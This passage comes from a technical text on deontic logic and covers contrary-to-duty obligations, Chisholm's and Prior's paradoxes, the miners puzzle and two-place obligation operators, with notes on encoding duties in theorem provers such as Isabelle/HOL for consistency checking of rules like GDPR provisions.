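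SDL yields the same result for the breach and the exception. Let f stand for "there is a fence", w for "there is a white fence" and s for "the cottage is by the sea". Rule 1 is O¬f.

- For an inland cottage with a fence, f and f → Ow give Ow. A white fence is a fence, so the inheritance rule gives Of, which contradicts O¬f.
- For a cottage by the sea, s and s → Pf give Pf. By definition this is ¬O¬f, which again contradicts O¬f.

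To resolve the two contradictions, the checker should withdraw O¬f if the property is by the sea, but keep O¬f if the property is inland and record that the owner has broken it.

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to treat both cases as exceptions, letting rule 2 defeat rule 1 once there is a fence. This removes the contradiction, but the logic then no longer registers a breach. Prakken and Sergot object that a violated duty still applies, and that a logic in which rule 2 defeats rule 1 cannot express why the inland owner owes a fine. Hatschka and colleagues similarly argue that rewording rule 2 as "there may be a fence if it is white" gives up the original prohibition to some extent. The objection seems decisive for any program that reports violations, because an owner could otherwise escape rule 1 by breaking it.

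A solver can do part of the sorting. It can confirm that the condition of rule 2, that there is a fence, is incompatible with what rule 1 requires, because f and ¬f are jointly unsatisfiable. The condition of rule 3 is compatible with rule 1, since a cottage can be by the sea and have no fence. A condition that rules out fulfilling the earlier duty suggests a contrary-to-duty obligation but does not prove one, because the museum's notice gives the same result on both readings. To decide that case, somebody has to know whether a visitor who leaves the flash off has still done something wrong.

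### Rival duties: Plato's and Sartre's dilemmas

In the usual modern version of *Plato's dilemma*, a parent has promised to meet a friend for lunch, but their child is choking. The parent breaks the promise by going to the hospital. The emergency alone does not break it, since the child could be choking while the parent sits at lunch. The case resembles the asparagus example in this respect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people are also inclined to call it an exception to the general duty to keep appointments.

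One difference is what the agent owes afterwards. The parent should at least explain to the friend what happened, whereas a guest who ate asparagus with her fingers has nothing to explain. This suggests that the promise still counted for something and that the child's need outweighed it. People may disagree about how to classify particular cases, but the classification affects the record more than the advice, because the parent should go to the hospital however a translator classifies the promise.

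The friend might also agree to move the lunch to Tuesday. The two of them have then replaced the old duty, not broken, cancelled or outweighed it. Dong and colleagues keep such revisions separate from remedies for a breach, and a checker should do the same by updating the list of commitments before testing it.

In *Sartre's dilemma*, neither duty is stronger. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. Ann's two promises about meeting Jones have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a *conflict* as any set of duties that an agent cannot fulfil together, and a *dilemma* as a conflict in which no duty overrides the other. By these definitions, Plato's dilemma is a conflict but not a dilemma.

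A checker should report Sartre's case as a real conflict, because the agent cannot satisfy both commitments and nothing on the list determines which should give way. It should report Plato's case as a conflict with a known solution. If the list does not rank the duties, the program should prompt the user for a ranking rather than conclude that a parent committed to both keeping appointments and saving children has incoherent values. The asparagus and seaside fence cases are not conflicts. An inland fence is a violation, and the checker should report it as one.

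SDL cannot support these distinctions. On its own, it does not detect Plato's conflict. We can add an operator ◇ for "it is possible that" and the principle that whatever ought to be is possible. If m stands for keeping the lunch date and c for taking the child to hospital, Om and Oc combine into O(m ∧ c), which now implies ◇(m ∧ c). But m ∧ c is impossible in the circumstances, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the same result as for Sartre's case.

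Hatschka and colleagues avoid this by giving the child's duty a higher priority, so their program returns a single answer, in which the parent ought to help. They also allow for several lesser duties together matching a greater one, which a pairwise ranking would miss.

After reporting a dilemma, the program may still need to reason about the agent's other duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with two conflicting duties about Jones who also ought to visit Tom, and ought to give Tom a letter if the visit takes place. The program should still conclude that this person ought to give Tom the letter, because that duty has nothing to do with Jones. Logics that tolerate conflicts by giving up one of the principles behind deontic explosion also lose this inference. Newer logics, called *adaptive logics*, suspend those principles only for the duties that conflict.

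### What a forbidden act commits one to

Under many moral rules, one act commits a person to another. Stealing, for example, commits the thief to making amends. In his first system, von Wright wrote this kind of commitment as O(p → q). Arthur Prior showed in 1954 that under this formula, a forbidden act commits a person to every other act, so stealing would also commit the thief to adultery.

1. O¬s, because stealing is forbidden.
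2. ¬s logically entails s → d, because the arrow is true whenever its first part is false.
3. The inheritance rule gives O(s → d).

If O(s → d) means that stealing commits you to adultery, then a ban on theft commits every thief to adultery, and equally to murder. This is *Prior's paradox of derived obligation*. The same steps made Chisholm's third sentence redundant under WW. Hansen's *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* reports that Prior thought the result suggested the morality of "might as well be hanged for a sheep as a lamb". The result also conflicts with the ordinary meaning of commitment, since a thief does a second wrong by failing to make amends but not by failing to commit adultery.

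The narrow-scope formula s → Od has the same problem. It follows from ¬s, so in this sense too, stealing "commits" anyone who does not steal to adultery.

Von Wright responded to Prior's paradox in 1956 by withdrawing his formula and introducing the first two-place operator for conditional obligation. Much later he went back to the original formula and described the paradox as a mere variant of Ross's.

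In 2005 Sven Danielsson tried to keep the formula and restrict the inheritance rule instead. His rule lets us infer Op from O(p ∧ q) only if q could be either true or false while p is false. This blocks the derivation above. To get O(s → d) from O¬s, we would have to infer it from O((s → d) ∧ ¬s), but whenever s → d is false, you steal, so ¬s cannot be true.

Hansen shows that any unrelated duty brings the paradox back. Suppose you also ought to write a letter, l.

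1. O¬s and Ol combine into O(¬s ∧ l).
2. ¬s is equivalent to (s → d) ∧ (s → ¬d), since you avoid stealing exactly when stealing would "imply" both adultery and fidelity.
3. Regrouping gives O((s → d) ∧ ((s → ¬d) ∧ l)).
4. If s → d is false, you are a faithful thief. The rest of the formula is then true if you write your letter and false if you do not, and either is possible.
5. Danielsson's condition is met, so O(s → d) follows.

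Almost everyone has more than one duty, so the restriction gives a checker very little protection.

Hansen also describes two readings on which the result is harmless. If Op means that a sanction follows unless p is true, O(s → d) means that a thief who is faithful to his wife is liable to punishment, which is correct because he is a thief. If Op means that p is necessary for meeting all the demands of some code, O(s → d) means that a faithful thief has not met them all, which is also correct. Both readings seem right for the formula, but on neither does it express a commitment. A translator should therefore not write "stealing commits you to making amends" as O(s → q), and a program should not turn O(s → d) back into English as "if you steal, you ought to commit adultery".

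### Advice that depends on what the agent knows

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) takes the *miners case* from Derek Parfit. Every duty in the case has the same aim, and nobody has done anything wrong. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Water is rising, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft.

| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
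|---|---|---|
| Block A | All live | All drown |
| Block B | All drown | All live |
| Block neither | One drowns | One drowns |

The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. If they think the two locations equally likely, blocking a shaft costs five lives on average and blocking neither costs one. Yet it also seems right that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. With narrow scope, these sensible statements contradict each other:

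1. inA ∨ inB, because the miners are in one shaft or the other.
2. inA → O(blockA).
3. inB → O(blockB).
4. Suppose inA. Modus ponens, the inference from p and "if p, q" to q, gives O(blockA), and therefore O(blockA) ∨ O(blockB).
5. Suppose inB. Modus ponens gives O(blockB), and therefore O(blockA) ∨ O(blockB).
6. One of the suppositions is true, so O(blockA) ∨ O(blockB).
7. But the rescuers ought to block neither, so O(¬blockA) and O(¬blockB). By axiom D, neither O(blockA) nor O(blockB) is true, which contradicts line 6.

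A shorter argument needs only one of the conditionals. If the miners are in A, the rescuers are obliged to block A. They are not obliged to block A, so the miners are not in A. Kolodny and MacFarlane remark that nobody can locate the miners by reflecting on a moral predicament, but a solver given these formulas will derive that the miners are not in A.

The rescuers are right to block neither shaft, even though they know that this is not the best action in light of all the facts. One reply is that "ought" concerns what is best in that sense, so it is false that they ought to block neither. But such an "ought" is little use to people who have to act without all the facts.

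An alternative is to make "ought" depend on what the agent knows, and to replace the conditionals with "if we *know* that the miners are in A, we ought to block A", and likewise for B. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the original conditionals, without "know", sound true, and that this view cannot explain advice. If a bystander who knows where the miners are says "No, you ought to block A", she is disagreeing with the rescuers, not commenting on what they know. Giving "ought" an objective and a subjective sense also fails to explain this disagreement, because the bystander and the rescuers would be using the word in different senses. Two senses would not be enough either, since a third party who knows how the water will flow, but not where the miners are, would need another.

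Giving O wide scope, as in O(inA → blockA), stops the derivation at line 4. But if we add that the miners *must* be in one of the shafts, then they are in A or B in every ideal world, the rescuers block the corresponding shaft in each of those worlds, and it follows that the rescuers ought to block a shaft. The two-place operator stops both arguments, provided that the ranking of worlds can change with the information. If the ranking is fixed, "block a shaft" is best given that the miners are in A and best given that they are in B, so it is also best given that they are in A or B.

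Kolodny and MacFarlane reject modus ponens. They evaluate "ought" relative to an information state, the set of worlds compatible with what the agent knows. "If the miners are in A" removes the worlds where they are in B, and relative to the remaining worlds the rescuers ought to block A. But if the miners are in A and the rescuers don't know it, the rescuers' information state still includes worlds where the miners are in B. The conditional and its if-clause can therefore both be true while "we ought to block A" is false. Modus ponens remains safe when the agent knows the if-clause is true, because the clause then removes no worlds. It is also safe when the conclusion is an ordinary factual claim, as in "If the miners are in A, they have a jackhammer."

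Willer (2012), in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, accepts most of this analysis but keeps modus ponens. For Willer, each premise changes the information against which we evaluate the next line. Supposing that the miners are in A makes "we ought to block A" true and the earlier statement that the rescuers are not obliged to block A false. The supposition leads to no contradiction, so we can conclude nothing about where the miners are. This account gives up *monotonicity*, the principle that a conclusion which follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Reasoning by cases fails too, because the rescuers already know "A or B", whereas each case supposes that they have learnt the location.

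Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning*, reports a fairly broad consensus that a better account of logical consequence can reconcile modus ponens with the miners puzzle, then offers a new counterexample to modus ponens. Boylan, in *Miners and modals*, finds the same puzzle in the "should" that expresses expectation and proposes a solution based on probability. Caso, in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, develops another alternative to Kolodny and MacFarlane's account. The debate is still open, but both main parties agree that the rescuers cannot conclude that they ought to block a shaft merely by supposing that the miners are in it.

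An ordinary solver reasons by cases and its notion of consequence is monotonic, so the practical repair is to put the rescuers' knowledge into the conditions. Let kA mean "the rescuers know that the miners are in A", and kB mean "the rescuers know that the miners are in B". The duties become kA → O(blockA), kB → O(blockB) and (¬kA ∧ ¬kB) → O(¬blockA ∧ ¬blockB), which are consistent with inA ∨ inB. If a reliable bystander then reveals the location, kA or kB becomes true and the advice changes. Kolodny and MacFarlane's objections count against this as an account of English, but they matter less for a program that tests one group's commitments and can add the bystander's information as a new fact.

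It is hard to notice when to do this, because the wording seldom shows it. Saint-Croix and Thomason consider a player who picks one of three face-down cards and wins only with a picture card. When the dealer turns the cards over, the player can naturally say that he ought to have picked the one on the right, although he could not have known that. They find that people usually mean "ought" in this objective sense, and that a case where "ought" depends on what the person knows takes some work to set up.

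### A sorting procedure

The following questions compare a sentence "if p, you ought to q" with every other duty on the list. They need asking again whenever someone adds a rule, because the answers can change. For example, "if there is a fence, it must be white" is an ordinary conditional duty until someone bans fences, which makes it a contrary-to-duty obligation.

1. Will the agent know whether p is true when the time comes to act? If not, replace p with "the agent knows that p", and write down separately what to do in ignorance.
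2. Given p, can the agent do q and also fulfil the other duty? If so, this is an ordinary conditional duty and there is nothing to resolve.
3. If not, does p itself go against the other duty, as having a fence goes against "no fence"? If it does, ask whether the agent is still at fault after doing q. If so, the sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation: keep both duties and report a violation. If not, it is an exception.
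4. If p does not go against the other duty, does an agent who does q owe anyone an explanation or amends for leaving that duty unfulfilled? If not, the sentence is an exception. Add "unless p" to the other duty and to any contrary-to-duty obligation that depends on it.
5. If the agent does owe something, the duties are rivals. Where one is stronger, record the priority and report the conflict as settled. Where neither is, report an unresolved conflict.

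## Encoding conditional duties with a two-place operator

A translator can use the sorting questions to identify sentences that state contrary-to-duty obligations, but not to formalize them. Both ways of combining O with the arrow fail because p → q is true whenever p is false. A popular remedy is to express conditional duties with a single two-place operator, O(q|p), which means "given p, it ought to be that q".

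### Ranking the worlds

SDL divides possible worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, so it does not distinguish bad outcomes from worse ones. Contrary-to-duty obligations need that distinction because they concern what is best once a duty has been violated. Bengt Hansson, in 1969, and David Lewis, in 1973, therefore ranked the worlds from better to worse. On their approach, O(q|p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p is true.

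An unconditional duty Oq is the special case O(q|⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth, so it means that q holds in the best worlds overall. P(q|p), "given p, it is permitted that q", means ¬O(¬q|p). Lennart Åqvist later built a series of axiom systems on this idea, called E, F and G from weakest to strongest.

Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, explain the axioms in plain words. Two of them are the SDL axioms K and D with a condition attached. K becomes "O(q → r|p) and O(q|p) together imply O(r|p)", and D becomes "if p is possible, O(q|p) and O(¬q|p) are not both true". System E lacks this version of D, and system F adds it.

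"Best" can be defined in two ways. A p-world is *maximal* if no p-world is strictly better, and *optimal* if it is at least as good as every p-world. The definitions can differ when some worlds are incomparable, as they may be in a dilemma. Suppose that neither of Ann's options, meeting Jones or staying away, is better than the other, and that they are not equally good either. Both worlds are then maximal, so neither option is obligatory under the first definition. But neither world is optimal, so under the second definition there are no best worlds. Every statement is then vacuously true in all the best worlds, which makes everything obligatory and brings back deontic explosion. The same thing happens under both definitions if the worlds keep getting better without end. System F excludes these cases with the *limit assumption*, which guarantees at least one best world for every condition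 that is possible.

### Chisholm's sentences in four worlds

With the new operator, Chisholm's sentences become Og, O(t|g), O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g. The two conditional duties now have the same form, as Carmo and Jones require. The four combinations of going and telling give four worlds to rank, with 1 as the best.

| World | All four hold | Only sentence 1 fails | Only sentence 2 fails | Only sentence 3 fails |
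|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Goes without telling | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Stays without telling | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Stays but tells | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Let the actual world be the one where Jones stays without telling, so that ¬g is true. Under the first ranking:

- Og is true, because Jones goes in the best world overall.
- O(t|g) is true, because going and telling (1) beats going without telling (2).
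- O(¬t|¬g) is true, because staying without telling (3) beats staying but telling (4).

The set is therefore consistent. The other rankings, each fitting a slightly different story, show that the sentences are independent. If the neighbours would rather manage alone, the best thing is to stay at home and say nothing, so sentence 1 fails. If they hate being telephoned, Jones ought to turn up unannounced, so sentence 2 fails. If a false promise of help would keep them calm, sentence 3 fails. Sentence 4 fails under the first ranking if Jones goes in the actual world. The other three sentences stay true, because whether a duty holds depends on the ranking and not on which world is actual.

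The two-place operator also avoids the empty duties of the WW rendering. Under the first ranking, O(¬g → t) is still true because Jones goes in the best world. But O(t|¬g) is false, so the duty to go no longer determines what Jones ought to do if he stays.

### What Jones ought to do now

The price of this repair becomes clear when we ask what Jones, sitting at home, should do about the telephone. Deontic detachment still works:

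1. O(t|g), from sentence 2.
2. O(g → t), by an axiom of system E that lets us move a condition inside the operator as the first part of an arrow.
3. Og, from sentence 1.
4. Ot, by K.

Factual detachment fails. Both ¬g and O(¬t|¬g) are true in the actual world, but O¬t is false because, in the best world overall, Jones tells his neighbours he is coming. Won (2021) explains in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* that this happens because the actual world need not be among the best ones. The logic therefore implies that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and does not imply that he ought not to. Won calls this "deeply unsatisfactory", and it would also be unsatisfactory to a user who asked a checker for advice.

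One solution is to put the facts into the condition and ask what Jones ought to do given ¬g. This gives the right answer, O(¬t|¬g). But somebody has to choose which facts to include, and may include too many. O(p|p) is an axiom, because the best p-worlds are all p-worlds. If Jones is already on the telephone telling his neighbours he is coming, and the program adds this to the condition, it follows that he ought to be telling them. The axiom is harmless as a statement about rankings, but a program should not translate O(¬g|¬g) back into English as "if Jones stays at home, he ought to stay at home".

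A duty can also fail to carry over when a condition is added. Suppose Jones ought to feed his cat, Oc. It does not follow that he ought to feed it if he stays at home, because in the best world where he stays, the cat might go unfed. Even in G, the strongest of Åqvist's systems, a duty is guaranteed to hold under an added condition only if that condition is permitted, and staying at home is not. The translator therefore has to write O(c|g) and O(c|¬g) separately. This is tedious for a long list of commitments, since every contrary-to-duty obligation creates a new condition under which the translator must restate all the unrelated duties.

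Adding factual detachment to the logic as an extra rule brings back the old contradiction, since ¬g and O(¬t|¬g) then give O¬t, which conflicts with Ot. A shorter derivation uses the axiom O(¬g|¬g), which together with ¬g gives O¬g and so conflicts with Og. The same argument works for any true statement, so whatever is the case ought to be the case, which is half of the result that discredited Mally's system in 1939.

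Giving up deontic detachment as well would still leave the pragmatic oddity, the duty to keep a promise (Ok) and also to apologise for breaking it (Oa). Factual detachment derives Oa from O(a|¬k) and ¬k, and Oa then combines with Ok just as it did in SDL. If the program also includes the rule that nobody can apologise for a breach that did not happen, the two duties contradict each other.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem as Job van Eck put it in 1982. Detachment should be possible, because we cannot take a conditional duty seriously if it never leads to an unconditional one. But it should also be impossible, because it would make two conditional duties with true conditions and opposite contents inconsistent, and they need not be.

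Some logics restrict detachment instead. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives a version of Chisholm's set in which a manager ought to review a budget, ought to submit it for approval if she reviews it, and ought not to submit it if she does not. The logic derives a duty only if the duty's content is consistent with the facts. If the manager does not review the budget, the logic derives the duty not to submit it but not the duty to review it. That is good advice for the manager, but a program that reports violations would have to look for them in the rules, because the broken duty is not among the conclusions.

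### Carmo and Jones's ideal and actual duties

Carmo and Jones keep factual detachment and split unconditional duties into two kinds. In their logic, O(q|p) means that wherever p is a settled fact, it ought to be that q, if q is possible. They distinguish two ways for a fact to be settled. It may be *fixed* given what people have decided to do, or it may be *unavoidable*, meaning that it would hold whatever they decided. Each has its own rule of detachment:

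- If p is fixed, and q and ¬q are both still open, O(q|p) gives the *actual* duty Oₐq.
- If p is unavoidable, and people could have brought about either q or ¬q, O(q|p) gives the *ideal* duty Oᵢq.

Jones has decided to stay, so ¬g is fixed, but he can still choose whether to telephone. The first rule gives Oₐ¬t, meaning that he actually ought not to tell. His staying was avoidable, so ideally he ought to go and tell, Oᵢ(g ∧ t). Because the two duties have different operators, they do not combine to produce a contradiction or a duty to turn up unannounced. The requirement that q and ¬q both be open also prevents Jones from having an actual duty to stay at home merely because he is staying.

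The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether ideal or actual duties are supposed to guide action. They cannot both do so, since Jones cannot fulfil both. If only actual duties do, Jones can escape his duty to go by deciding not to, even while he still has time to change his mind. This seems a serious fault, and a checker would have the same fault if it treated every stated intention as a fixed fact. People often state their intentions when they ask for moral advice.

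The logic has nevertheless had a good reputation among software developers. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) provided the basis for its first theorem prover, and *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018) described it as "robust against contrary-to-duty scenarios". It is robust in the sense that Chisholm's set no longer produces a contradiction, but the mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen has found absurd consequences in several versions of the logic.

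Carmo and Jones's models specify, for each context, which propositions are obligatory in it. A context is a set of worlds, such as those where Jones stays at home. Four of the conditions on these models matter here:

- 5(b): whether a proposition is obligatory in a context depends only on which worlds *in that context* make it true.
- 5(d): if q is obligatory in a context and true only there, then "q, or we are outside that context" is obligatory in any wider context.
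- 5(e): an obligation in a context remains one in any narrower context where it is still possible to fulfil it.
- 5(f): a proposition that is obligatory in two contexts is obligatory in the two taken together.

In *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2017), Kjos-Hanssen used conditions 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) to prove that breaking one duty makes every unrelated proposition obligatory. Let b stand for "Jones burns down the barn", and assume he could burn it down or not, whether he goes or stays.

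1. Jones ought to go, so g is obligatory in the context of all worlds.
2. By 5(e), g is obligatory given g ∨ ¬b.
3. By 5(d), "g, or it is false that g ∨ ¬b" is obligatory in the context of all worlds. This is equivalent to g ∨ b.
4. By 5(e), g ∨ b is obligatory given ¬g, since Jones can still fulfil it by burning down the barn.
5. Among the worlds where he stays, g ∨ b is true exactly where b is. By 5(b), b is obligatory given ¬g.

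So if Jones stays at home, he ought to burn down the barn, which is the same absurdity that wide scope produces in SDL. Farjami and colleagues' program for checking moral explanations uses the 2013 version of the logic, which contains all three conditions.

Carmo and Jones published a revised system in 2022. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) derives a milder absurdity from it, this time without 5(d). A student may get an A, B, C, D or F in an exam.

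1. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A.
2. Given that the grade is C or D, it ought to be C.
3. Among A and B, "A or C" is true only of A. By 5(b), given A or B, the grade ought to be A or C.
4. Among C and D, "A or C" is true only of C. By 5(b), given C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
5. By 5(f), given A, B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
6. By 5(e), this still holds given B, C or D, since a C is still possible.
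7. Among B, C and D, "A or C" is true only of C. By 5(b), given B, C or D, the grade ought to be C.

A student who cannot get an A therefore ought to get a C, even though a B is available. Kjos-Hanssen checked the argument in Lean, a proof assistant, so avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting a premise or one of the three conditions. The premises, lines 1 and 2, seem unobjectionable.

If the grades are ranked A, B, C, D from best to worst, every line up to 5 is true, but line 6 is false because the best grade among B, C and D is a B. In a ranking, a duty is only sure to carry over to a narrower context if some of the best worlds remain in it, whereas 5(e) requires only that the duty can still be fulfilled. This weaker requirement is convenient because it would have let Jones's duty to feed his cat survive his staying at home. But it also lets "A or C" carry over, even though that was obligatory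 only because of the A.

In the 2017 paper, Kjos-Hanssen suggests that the conditions mix two meanings of "obligatory". In the first sense, a proposition is obligatory if it is true in all the ideal worlds of a context. "A or C" is then obligatory given all four grades, and 5(e) has to be weakened. In the second sense, a proposition is obligatory only if it picks out exactly the ideal worlds of the context. This makes 5(e) acceptable, but "A or C" is not obligatory given all four grades, because it includes a grade that is not ideal. Line 5 and the inheritance rule then both fail.

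The strongest version of Carmo and Jones's original 1997 system has a more serious problem. The 2026 paper proves that, with finitely many worlds, this version has only three kinds of model. In the first, nothing is obligatory. In the second, a proposition is obligatory only if it is true throughout the context. In the third, there is one forbidden world and the only duty is to avoid it. None of these can represent Jones's duty to go in the four-world story, because Jones stays at home in two of the worlds and the system can forbid only one.

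### Rules and judgements

Won argues that the choice between the two kinds of detachment is not the real difficulty, and first separates three stories that fit Chisholm's sentences. In the first story, Jones is out of town but can still catch a train tonight, so he ought to go and to tell. In the second, going would have been good, but no trains are running, so the duty to go no longer applies and he ought not to tell. In the third, Jones is a firefighter who has missed the last train. He still has a duty to help, he is breaking it, and he ought not to tell. Only the third story involves a contrary-to-duty obligation.

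An adequate logic must meet three requirements in this last story. It must represent the breach, with Og and ¬g both true. It must yield the new duty, O¬t. And it must not present Jones with a hard choice, because he does not face one. Won's *trilemma* is that a logic of ranked worlds can meet any two of these requirements but not all three.

| Version of the logic | Breach | New duty | No hard choice |
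|---|---|---|---|
| The actual world need not be among the best | Yes | No | Yes |
| The actual world is always among the best | No | Yes | Yes |
| Factual detachment without deontic detachment | Yes | Yes | No |

If the actual world is always among the best, Og implies g, so the second version cannot represent Jones's failure to go. In the third version, Og and O¬t together imply that Jones ought to go without telling.

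Won solves this by distinguishing *rules* from *judgements*. "You ought to keep your promise" can state a rule, which ranks keeping the promise above breaking it. The rule about apologies refines the ranking, so that keeping the promise is best, then breaking it and apologising, then breaking it without apologising. A judgement says what is best among the options that are left. Once the promise is broken, the first option is gone and the judgement is "you ought to apologise". The ranking has not changed, so the rule to keep the promise still holds and the agent has broken it. Rules and judgements have separate operators, so they do not combine into a duty to both keep the promise and apologise.

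English uses "ought" for both rules and judgements, and Won leaves open how to tell them apart in a given sentence. This is a gap in a theory of language, but it matters less for a consistency checker, because the rules usually come from the list of commitments, while the user asks for a judgement. Won's distinction is also easier to accept than Carmo and Jones's, since deciding to break a promise need not remove any options.

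Saint-Croix and Thomason reach a similar view from linguistics. They argue that no one has found a definitive solution to Chisholm's paradox because it combines several problems with no single solution: the meaning of an unconditional "ought" depends on context, conditional "oughts" are hard to formalise, and some "ought" sentences are *generic*, like "she jogs home from work", which stays true on a day when she takes the bus.

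For the first problem, they evaluate "ought" relative to the options that are still open, as in their card game. Saying that Jones is staying at home removes the options where he goes, and "he ought not to tell" is true relative to those that remain. Factual detachment is therefore not strictly valid, because its conclusion can be false while all the options are still open. However, it is safe once someone has asserted the fact. Each of Chisholm's four sentences is true and natural relative to some set of options, but no single set suits them all. We accept them together because we change the set as we read, without noticing.

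Saint-Croix and Thomason would rather explain conditional duties by combining "ought" with the ordinary "if" than use a primitive two-place operator. They think a theory that builds the meaning of a sentence out of its parts is generally preferable, and that a good one would make the special operator unnecessary. In their account, "if Jones stays" both takes us to a world where he stays and removes the options where he goes. Without the second step, the sentence would come out as "if Jones does not help his neighbours, he still ought to help them". This seems a better account of English than a special operator. In practice the results are often close, because O(¬t|¬g) also considers only the best of the worlds where Jones does not go. However, the operator cannot determine which facts to treat as settled.

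### Duties with dates

Another repair combines the two-place operator with dates, as in Daniel Rönnedal's version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. For example, on Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturday. On Monday it ought to be that you help on Friday, and that you do not apologise on Saturday if you have helped. By deontic detachment, it follows that on Monday it ought to be that you do not apologise on Saturday. On Friday you break the promise. From then on, it ought to be that you apologise on Saturday. The two duties about apologising do not conflict because they hold at different times.

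The logic permits factual detachment only when the condition is no longer about the future or is historically necessary, meaning that nothing can now prevent it. This answers van Eck's dilemma, because a conditional duty does lead to an unconditional one, but not too early. It also avoids the objection to Carmo and Jones, because if you decide on Monday to break the promise, you could still keep it, so your duty is still to keep it.

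Dates cannot help with Prakken and Sergot's rules about dogs and warning signs, because they all apply at once. Let d stand for "there is a dog" and w for "there is a warning sign".

1. O¬d, because there ought to be no dog.
2. O(¬w|¬d), because there ought to be no sign if there is no dog.
3. O(w|d), because there ought to be a sign if there is a dog.
4. d, because there is a dog.
5. Lines 1 and 2 give O¬w, by deontic detachment.
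6. Line 4 is about the present, so factual detachment applies, and lines 3 and 4 give Ow.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, and they still do if every statement has the same date. Giving the statements different dates would change the rules, which don't mean that having a dog on Tuesday requires a sign on Wednesday. Won observes that the ban on dogs still holds, and the owner is still breaking it, whether or not anyone can remove the dog. So the owner's ability to remove the dog doesn't show that the rules describe stages.

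Without factual detachment, ranking the possible worlds makes the rules about dogs and signs consistent. Having neither a dog nor a sign is best, and having a dog with a sign is better than having a dog without one. However, a dog owner has to ask what ought to be the case *given the dog* to learn that there should be a sign. Dates are therefore worth adding when commitments unfold in time, as promises and deadlines do, but it is still necessary to choose which facts to treat as settled.

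### The two-place operator in a proof assistant

These logics don't require a new theorem prover. Christoph Benzmüller and others developed LogiKEy, a method that defines each logic inside classical higher-order logic (HOL), which can quantify over properties as well as things. Isabelle/HOL and its model finder Nitpick can then reason in the defined logic. For system E, the programmer declares a relation "at least as good as" between worlds and defines O(q|p) as "every optimal p-world is a q-world". The whole encoding takes about thirty lines and is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in E if and only if its translation is valid in HOL. Benzmüller and colleagues report that encodings of both Åqvist's and Carmo and Jones's logics are available, so a user can test the same commitments in both.

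Whether a set of commitments is consistent can depend on properties of the ranking that none of them specifies. Parent and Benzmüller used their encoding to test Derek Parfit's argument for the "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Philosophers have proposed escaping the argument by denying that "better than" is transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Parent and Benzmüller found that replacing transitivity with certain weaker forms is enough to avoid the inconsistency. They also found that if "best" means maximal and the ranking is transitive, the claims are inconsistent only when there are finitely many worlds. Nitpick looks only for finite models, so when it finds none, the commitments may still be consistent, and the user needs a proof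 of a contradiction to rule that out.

Legislation contains many contrary-to-duty obligations. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, found one in Article 20 of the Act. High-risk AI systems must comply with the Act's requirements, and a provider who has reason to think that a system does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. They encoded selected examples in Carmo and Jones's logic, and Isabelle's tools handled them successfully. To give Article 20 the shape of Chisholm's set, however, they added that the provider of a system that complies *must not* take corrective action. They acknowledge in a note that "need not" might be more accurate. With "need not", no duty conflicts with the duty to act, so the paradox does not arise. A translator should check whether the source text contains a duty *not* to act before choosing a more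 complicated logic.

The standard demonstration of LogiKEy comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, combined two of its rules with a duty from outside it and a fact:

1. Personal data must be processed lawfully.
2. If someone has processed the data unlawfully, the data must be erased.
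3. If the processing was lawful, the data must be kept, for instance because of an agreement with a customer.
4. Someone has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

In SDL, the researchers gave rule 2 narrow scope and rule 3 wide scope, the same mixture as in WN. Nitpick found no model, and a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. The provers also derived both that Peter's data ought to be erased and that they ought not to be erased. Since everything follows from a contradiction, the provers could also derive that someone ought to kill Mary, another person named in the file. In system E, with two-place operators for all three rules, Nitpick found a model of the whole set and a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary.

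The test in system E did not repeat the question a company would most want answered, whether to erase the data, but we can work out the answer by hand. Given that the data are protected *and* that the processing was unlawful, rule 2 implies that they ought to be erased. Given only that they are protected, rules 1 and 3 imply by deontic detachment that they ought *not* to be erased, because the best worlds are those where the processing was lawful. A program that recorded the breach as a fact but left it out of the condition would therefore find the rules consistent and advise the company to keep data that the law requires it to delete.

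## Encoding duties as rules that can be broken

Most rule engines and satisfiability solvers have no operator for "ought", so a translator who uses one has to build duties out of ordinary rules and facts. Several published methods do this and give Jones sensible advice about the telephone without contradiction, but some of them don't record that he did something wrong. This can be tested by telling the program that Jones stays at home and checking whether its output still shows a broken duty. The missing record matters to someone who has to collect the fine for an inland fence, though it may not matter to someone who only wants advice.

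### Hard constraints

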